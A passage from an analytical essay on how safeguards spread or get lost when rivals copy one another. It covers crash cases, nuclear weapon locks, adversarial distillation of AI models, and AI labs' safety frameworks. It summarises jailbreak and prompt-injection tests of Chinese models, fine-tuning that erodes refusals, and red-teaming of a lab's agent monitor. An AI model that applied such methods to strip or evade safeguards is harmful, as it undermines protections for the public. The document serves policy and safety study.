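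That left the operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found that removing the second employee had made this lack of oversight worse.

Uber lost both safeguards because they were a daily burden, in wages or in awkward engineering, and the car could drive without them. Both were easy to see, since anyone on the pavement could count the people in a test car and Volvo advertised its emergency braking, so visibility explains little here. The second employee is a hard case for the four questions, which only work if somebody knows that a measure is a safeguard, because by Uber's account this employee was there to take notes. A company that wants to keep its safeguards therefore has to look for the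 ones that nobody planned.

The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, an Uber manager who had previously worked on Google's cars, had emailed Uber executives days before the crash. He warned that Uber's cars were having too many accidents and recommended putting two people in each car again. Like Indonesia's American-trained officers, he had relevant knowledge but lacked the authority to apply it.

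After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in its test cars and removed the one-second delay before emergency braking. It also changed its radar to avoid interfering with Volvo's emergency braking, which it then left on. Uber could evidently have afforded these safeguards before the crash.

### Copying or competition?

Boeing and Uber were each trying to catch up quickly with a rival, which can happen without imitation. Neither copied a missing safeguard from that rival. Boeing did not get its reliance on one sensor from Airbus, and the NTSB did not trace Uber's decision about operators to Google.

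Boeing's 787 is a useful comparison because it was a new design rather than a response to a rival's. Regulators around the world grounded it in January 2013 after batteries failed on two aircraft. The NTSB found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA, much as the House committee did with the 737 MAX. Critics of Boeing blame a wider change in its priorities after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, and point out that it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. If they are right, Boeing might well have skimped on safety in a completely new aircraft too.

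Copying contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, since Boeing needed MCAS only because it had put large new engines on an old, low airframe. The link between imitation and Uber's crash is weaker. Google's example led Uber to build self-driving cars, but Uber made its own decisions about braking and staffing.

Latecomers can catch up without losing safeguards. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in a profile published by Schmidt Sciences, says that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on measures of safety. China entered both fields late and learned much from abroad. It grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. The four questions may help explain this record. Crashes are impossible to hide, the airline loses its own aircraft and customers, and imported airliners come with manuals and maintenance schedules.

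### Locks on nuclear weapons

Occasionally a country wants its rival to copy a safeguard and tells it how. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by higher authorities. American officials became interested in these locks around 1960, when members of Congress visited NATO bases and saw how few American soldiers guarded the nuclear weapons there. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The early locks were fairly simple switches that interrupted the arming circuit. Engineers built later versions deep into the warhead, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

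A Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a nuclear war as easily as an American officer could, so the United States had a reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech. The Soviet Union later fitted its own, but it is hard to tell how much the American information helped, because the Soviet Union also had strong reasons of its own to keep control of its officers.

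The United States was less willing to share locks later. When China asked for help with them in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought an explanation would reveal too much about American warheads. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani weapon. They considered sharing the locks with Pakistan but decided against it, partly because of legal limits on helping another country with nuclear weapons. According to a 2007 New York Times report, the United States spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan, such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a secret way to disable their weapons.

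In "Keep your enemies safer" (2024), Ding argues that this pattern depends on how complex the technology is. A country can pass on a simple safeguard as an idea, and the recipient's engineers can work out the rest. A complex one requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and can't easily write down. Engineers from both countries then have to talk at length about real weapons, which makes it much more likely that someone will give away a secret. Governments will accept this risk only if their scientists already know and trust one another.

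The locks of 1962 were simple enough to describe in a speech, but by the 1990s locks had become too complex for that. Ding contrasts China with Russia, whose weapons laboratories built close ties with American ones in the 1990s and worked with them on warhead security. Similar American contacts with China had barely started when accusations of espionage ended them.

With only four cases, it is difficult to separate the effect of a safeguard's complexity from the effect of politics. Russia in the 1990s was a former enemy in trouble, and the US government badly wanted to secure Russian weapons. China was a rising power that Americans suspected of stealing warhead designs, so in 1999 an American president might have refused it even a simple lock.

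Ding's account adds a fifth question, which is whether the owner can explain a safeguard without explaining the capability it protects. The locks also show that visibility is partly a choice, because the Americans could decide to describe them to outsiders who could not see them.

A state with access to locks for its nuclear weapons may not use them. Britain is America's closest nuclear ally, yet the BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until the late 1990s. British submarine crews can still fire without a code from outside. Commanders may object to locks that political leaders want, because they worry that a lock might stop them from firing after an attack has destroyed the government. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that the US Air Force set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for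 years so that nothing would delay a launch, but the Air Force denies it.

### Should a country make its rivals safer?

A country has reason to share safeguards with a rival because a lock on the rival's weapon protects both sides. An accidental or unauthorised launch would hurt the country it hit, even if another country had failed to prevent it. The country sharing the lock gives up little if the rival already has the weapon and the lock does not make the weapon more powerful.

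The main objection to sharing weapon locks with a rival, apart from the danger of revealing designs, is that a rival with safer weapons may be more willing to deploy them. In the early 2000s, people believed that Pakistan stored its warheads separately from its missiles. That safeguard is crude but good, and locks could have given Pakistan the confidence to abandon it.

A made-up example shows when this objection is right. Suppose that a stored warhead carries 1 unit of risk and a warhead mounted on a missile carries 20. A lock cuts the risk of a mounted warhead by 90%, to 2 units. A country that already keeps its warheads mounted goes from 20 units to 2. But a country that takes its warheads out of storage because it now has locks goes from 1 unit to 2, so the lock has doubled its risk. Whether to share locks therefore depends on whether the rival would have mounted its warheads without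 them. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was keeping many missiles ready to fire, so locks probably made it safer. It was much less clear whether they would make Pakistan safer.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the United States may again want, for its own sake, to keep a competitor safer, but has to avoid advancing China's AI in the process. This is difficult because safety methods can also make a model more useful, so a country that shares one with a rival may also be sharing a capability. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train it to produce better ones. They did so partly to make AI safer, and the method also helped make ChatGPT popular.

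RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting than technical matters. A rival will learn little about building models from an accident report form. The form may not make the rival much safer either, since a lab can adopt a protocol without changing its practices. The same problem affects frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish their own rules.

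RAND also concludes from the history of the locks that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. If RAND and Ding are right, a government has to start building contact well before it urgently needs to share a complex safeguard, because trust takes years to develop. American and Chinese experts still have some contact over nuclear security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, writes that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject (NTI, 2026). In July 2026 it helped to hold unofficial talks outside Beijing, at a training centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

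## How fast AI models are copied, and whether their safeguards come too

AI developers have less choice about what they reveal to rivals than the United States had with its weapon locks, because rivals can learn from a model just by using it. Rivals now match many new models within months, and American developers accuse several Chinese labs of doing so partly by training on American models' answers. If so, the copies may have much of the originals' ability but few of their safeguards.

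### How long rivals take to catch up

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020. Almost two years later, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of about the same size. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that a shortage of computing power had held back developers of similar models the most, followed by a shortage of expertise.

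Rivals needed less than two years, though. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a larger and better model, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Dating a lab's progress by its announcements can therefore make the lab seem slower than it was.

The lag was much shorter for reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, without publishing its training method or showing users the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, less than seven weeks after the finished version of o1 came out.

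Government institutes now measure lags by testing the models themselves. They take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and find the older closed model with the most similar scores. The lag is the time between the two release dates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking skills in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives similar figures for the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

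| Model to match | Model that roughly matched it | Lag | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) | 24 months | Size and design |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | R1 (January 2025) | 4 months | Published benchmark scores |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months | CAISI's tests of general ability |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months | Hacking tests by CAISI and AISI |
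| Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 7 months | A long simulated attack by AISI |

The last two rows differ because they come from different tests. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack a simulated company network. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on this long attack, but AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

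Public benchmarks can completely hide a gap between models. On one public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.0%. The public questions may have been in the training data, and the mathematics test is now too easy to separate good models from better ones.

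A follower with a short lag can still be far behind today's leader. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and scored 21.4%. CAISI reports that Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 32%.

AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. On one measure, an open-weight model soon did. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August and that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance.

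### Copying or independent discovery

None of these lags proves that anyone copied anything. The computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, by a factor of about four a year on the estimates mentioned earlier in connection with DeepSeek. If everyone benefits from that fall, a lab that trains with a fraction *r* of the leader's computing will match the leader's model after

log(1/*r*) / log 4 years.

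A lab with half the leader's computing power would be six months behind, and a lab with a tenth would be about 20 months behind, even if neither ever looked at the leader's product. A lag of four to seven months would correspond to having between 63% and 45% of the leader's computing power.

Chinese labs probably have much less than that for their largest training runs, because American export controls limit which chips they can buy. If so, something else is shortening the lag, perhaps better methods of their own, knowledge of which approach worked for the leader, or distillation. The formula can't be used to separate these causes, and its estimate is only as accurate as the factor of four.

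DeepSeek's R1 was partly emulation. OpenAI had shown that a model could become much better at mathematics and programming by reasoning for longer, so DeepSeek knew the goal was reachable. But DeepSeek published its own training method, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes.

In January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). According to the Scientific American article cited earlier, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, which already contained plenty of AI-written text. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which makes DeepSeek's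 account more plausible, although a model can also learn from final answers.

### What a student model gets from its teacher

In distillation, a developer collects questions, has one model (the teacher) answer them, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its best image generator into smaller versions, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes such authorised use from "adversarial" distillation (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

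At each point in the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher used. If it gave that token 10%, the penalty is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, and if it gave 80%, the penalty is only about 0.2. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average penalty over millions of tokens. This doesn't require access to the teacher's parameters, training data or training code.

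Training a model on a stronger model's answers can work better than having it learn independently. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek tested this on a model with 32 billion parameters, using its own R1 as the stronger model. The smaller model solved 47.0% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition after learning by trial and error, as R1 had, and 72.6% after learning from about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers.

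The most useful thing to copy from a model is the reasoning that comes before its answer. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of its Opus 4.8 model and another on summaries of that reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the first solved 80.4% of the problems in a programming benchmark and the second 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning in security work. Neither experiment measures how much a rival gains from distillation on top of its own training, because both compare full reasoning only with summaries.

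A teacher's safeguards are in several places, and most of them are outside the model.

| Safeguard | Where it is | What a student can learn from the teacher's answers | Once anyone can download the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | The teacher's parameters | How to refuse, if its training data include refusals | Others can train it away |
| Filters on questions and answers | Separate software | Nothing about how they work | Each new owner decides whether to add filters |
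| Monitoring and bans | The developer's servers and staff | Nothing | Nobody can monitor private copies |
| Identity checks | The sign-up process | Nothing | Nobody has to sign up |

The student's developer could build all of these safeguards itself. But distillation saves much of the work of reproducing an ability and very little of the work of making it safe, so a lab in a hurry will make more progress on ability than on safety. In terms of the four questions about safeguards, the product works without them, and they mostly benefit other people.

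The teacher's safeguards still offer some protection, because a student can't learn directly from an answer that the teacher refused to give. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because the safeguards got in the way, and switched to models it thought were less protected. But Anthropic found in its research that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges hardly touched on those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for nearly everything.

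### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Google reported a distillation campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic reported the largest numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It alleged that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

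In its September report, Anthropic accused seven labs and gave much larger numbers for five of them.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
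| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Traffic varied widely around these averages; Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. DeepSeek's total is about eighty times what Anthropic reported in February. DeepSeek's campaign may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

Not every exchange was meant to teach a student model. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers without telling them where the answers came from. Some of those exchanges may have served only to answer a customer.

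OpenAI made its own accusations on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an operation that began by early July and aimed to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or got into stored conversations. On 20 November, OpenAI published a broader report on its defences, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. By then the company was banning thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

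The US government backed the companies in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

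The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but the American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence through account records and technical data, in some cases to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic has an interest in being believed because it competes with the accused labs and argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. Still, OpenAI, Google and three government agencies have reported the same kind of activity, so Anthropic's claim is unlikely to be baseless.

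### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

Even if every accusation is true, distillation might explain only a small part of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats how much distillation helps as the core question, and points out that prominent early research on reasoning also built on Google's Gemini. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions.

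Neither side's statements establish how much labs benefit from distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeats the company's claim that overseas labs have used distillation extensively to keep pace with American ones, but a lab can use a method often and gain little from it. eSecurity Planet reports China's reply that the technique is widely used, which is consistent with either a large or a small benefit.

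Anthropic has some evidence that the labs copying its models highly value the answers they collect. When it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A lab would be unlikely to do this if it learned nothing from the answers. The quantities are also large enough to matter. DeepSeek got a big improvement from 800,000 examples in its own experiment, and most of the alleged campaigns of 2026 were several times that size.

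But distillation can't fully explain how rivals catch up. If it were enough by itself, any company with an account and a modest budget could have done so. A student model needs a good base model before it can make use of a teacher's reasoning, and training one takes chips, data and skill. DeepSeek also published more efficient designs, which did not come from a chatbot's answers. CNAS lists industrial espionage and getting more computing power as two other ways China could close the gap.

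Recent efforts to block distillation may now provide a better test of how much Chinese labs depended on it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave early evidence that new defences had left distillers with 90 to 99% less data. O'Shei reports that when OpenAI used AI models to attack its own defences, 54.0% of attempts extracted hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% did from GPT-6.2 Astra. If Chinese labs depended heavily on this reasoning, the models they train from now on should fall further behind.

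If the lag stays the same, however, the result will be inconclusive, because the labs may still be using data they collected earlier, buying conversations from third parties or learning from a less protected model. Anthropic's percentage also covers only the extraction it can detect.

These defences also have drawbacks. According to 许, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. A developer that cares less about copying has a reason to keep such customers. O’Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning takes a safeguard away from honest users, because the reasoning is often where they first notice an automated agent going wrong.

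### Do the copies lack safeguards?

In February Anthropic stated as fact that distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but two sentences later said only that they were "unlikely to retain" them. The post gave no measurements for either claim. By September Anthropic was saying that safeguards "do not transfer", which is clearly true of filters and account checks. Others have tested the separate question of whether the distilled models are less safe.

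In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that, under a common jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test in July 2026. CAISI wrote 30 obviously malicious requests for help with hacking and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Another test used 31 public attacks that hid instructions in the emails and documents a model was working on. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

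GLM-5.2's safeguards had a large gap, though. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack on real software, without stating a malicious purpose, and it never refused. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models.

CAISI tested the American models with all their filters on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI servers, without any filters that Z.ai uses on its own service. This is the right comparison for an open-weight model, because a criminal can run it the same way, though it would be an unfair judgement of Z.ai's service. CAISI adds that anyone who has the model's weights can also remove its refusals, so the tests show only how easy misuse is for people who leave them in place. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks at first but complied after testers asked again a few times.

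The results for GLM-5.3 were worse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which was comparing a rival's product with its own. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's, because the model, requests and techniques were all different.

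Chinese models tend to have weaker safeguards than American ones, but they vary a lot. Resistance to jailbreaks seems to have improved between DeepSeek's 2025 model and GLM-5.2, over the same months that distillation became far more common, according to Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against the idea that distillation itself makes these models unsafe, because the two tests used different requests and models from different companies.

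Distillation can weaken a student model's existing refusals even when the teacher's answers are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them further on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary exercises that an OpenAI model had written and answered. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with about 32% of harmful requests, up from about 5%, and a version of Meta's Llama 2 complied with about 16%, up from under 1%.

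A student model can sometimes also pick up its teacher's traits from unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes a teacher that was told to love owls and wrote only lists of numbers. After training on those lists, the student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The experiment did not test refusals, but if they transfer in the same way, a Chinese lab that trains its own base model on Claude's programming answers should not expect to get Claude's caution too.

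A lab can train its student model to refuse by including refusals in the training data, and whether it does depends mostly on what it wants. Chinese labs evidently can build restrictions into a distilled model when they have a strong reason to. Anthropic alleged in its February post that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

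Open release matters at least as much to a model's safeguards as distillation does. A lab that distils a rival's model and offers the result only through its own website can still protect it with filters, monitoring and bans, but a lab that publishes its model's file loses those protections for good, even if it developed everything independently. As a precaution, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's file for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use their most capable hacking models. After the two weeks, anyone could download GLM-5.3.

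The lag is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models of similar ability became public. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the file. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of a known attack is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used.

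## How AI labs copy one another's safety practices

Labs copy their rivals' safety practices as well as their models. The clearest example is the frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests its models for and says what the developer will do if it finds them. No lab had one before September 2023, and at least twelve had one by December 2025. A framework is easy to copy, since anyone can read it and a small team can write one in a few months. Following one is much harder, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab is following its own.

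### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises. For example, if tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter filters and protect the model better against theft. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

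OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its own policy, which it believes encouraged both rivals to adopt similar frameworks. It had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safer.

The order of events fits that account, but the labs also had other sources. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the idea to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and does not mention Anthropic. The British government also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is better evidence of copying. It cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies alongside guidance from METR and the British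 government. Google had evidently read its rivals' policies, though the footnote doesn't show what Google took from them.

Four days after Google published the first version of its framework, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai) was among them, and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, joined later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris deadline. A framework published after the Seoul summit is weaker evidence that a lab was copying a rival, because the lab may just have been keeping a promise to governments.

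METR's December 2025 comparison covers twelve developers, none of them Chinese, but China has its own safety commitments and frameworks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry body. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by how dangerous they are. They tested a range of models and found none in the red zone. The framework closely resembles the Western ones, but Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't make any of China's leading chatbots, so the framework is little evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot behaves.

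### What the copies keep

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies nine recurring elements, including capability thresholds, a schedule of tests and conditions for halting development. METR also notes substantial differences. For instance, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores to judge whether a model is dangerous, while most other developers do not.

The three oldest frameworks all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Google's and OpenAI's also have thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic's does not. All three are less definite about what the lab must do once a model reaches a threshold. The OpenAI column below describes its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new laws.

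| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | OpenAI (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When it promises to hold back | If it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards that it has yet to match | No public release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk | No release while the remaining risk is above the level it accepts |
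| Outside review of its risk assessment | Required if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important facts | Where appropriate | As available and appropriate |
| Protection against theft of the model | Keeps its 2025 protections; recommends a higher level for the whole industry | Recommends a level for each threshold | Lists controls and general security standards |

The commitment to stop has weakened the most. Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause in February 2026. Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to the public, but not before it develops the model further.

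Labs also promise little outside checking. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, criticizes Google for not explaining when it would involve outside experts or who inside the company can block a release. Anthropic makes a more specific promise to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but this review will not cover whether the results were safe.

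Security is a mixed case. The think tank RAND defined five levels of protection for a model's file. Level 5 should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them, but according to Anthropic, RAND considers that level impossible at present. In April 2026 Google raised its recommendation for models that could help with weapons or hacking from level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against disloyal employees and well-funded criminals. For a model that could replace a whole team of AI researchers, Google recommends level 4, but stresses that the entire industry must adopt it. Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4 to the industry, but does not promise to reach it alone.

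Most of this is what one would expect from the four questions about safeguards. Thresholds and tests are visible and fairly cheap, while a lab that pauses could lose its position in the market. The later versions are weaker in some ways but stricter in others. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which its 2023 policy did not require, and the GovAI reviewer suggests that Google do something similar.

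### Decoupling and the chemical industry

A lab can also copy a framework in full and ignore it. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them to. Following the rules strictly might interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps them on paper, carries on as before and avoids inspections that would expose the difference. This practice, called decoupling, is most likely when an organisation copies to gain legitimacy, since publishing the policy may be enough to earn approval.

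Researchers have studied a similar case in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical manufacturers' association launched Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution and safety. In its early years the association neither required outside checks nor expelled companies that broke the codes.

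In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. American law required plants to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used data on more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996 and accounted for each plant's size and industry. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

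Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in 2013, estimating that members' plants increased their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that membership cut accidents by about two thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI labs are similar, they will follow their frameworks more closely where a failure would hurt them than where it would hurt strangers.

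### Is there decoupling at AI labs?

Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's test on AI labs, because there is no equivalent of the toxic release data. A good test would need facts that every lab has to report, whether or not it has a framework, such as serious incidents or the dates of safety tests, and enough labs without frameworks for comparison. The evidence so far consists of scorecards, a few outside inspections and the labs' own admissions.

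Scorecards mostly measure what companies publish. In "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 16 companies' public conduct against promises that 15 of them made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, although theft would hurt the labs themselves. Those scores may be low because companies keep their security measures secret, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a company had no protections.

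In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other developers a D or D−. The grades are based on policies, test results and other information, so a low grade can reflect a weak policy or a broken promise.

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Critics regarded the delay as a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google called the early release experimental.

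Anthropic (2026) reports that in its policy's first year it finished one set of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and designed the tests in one area without the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. Some of its remedies changed the policy to fit its practice. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, about a week before its stricter security standard first applied to a model, it also narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

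Each of these changes may have been made for good reasons. But a lab that rewrites a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient will never break it. To detect this, an outsider has to compare the lab's conduct with the earlier version as well as the current one. Anthropic makes that possible by keeping old versions and a list of changes online.

Outside inspections provide stronger evidence, though few have taken place. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise showed that the monitoring was more than a written policy. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

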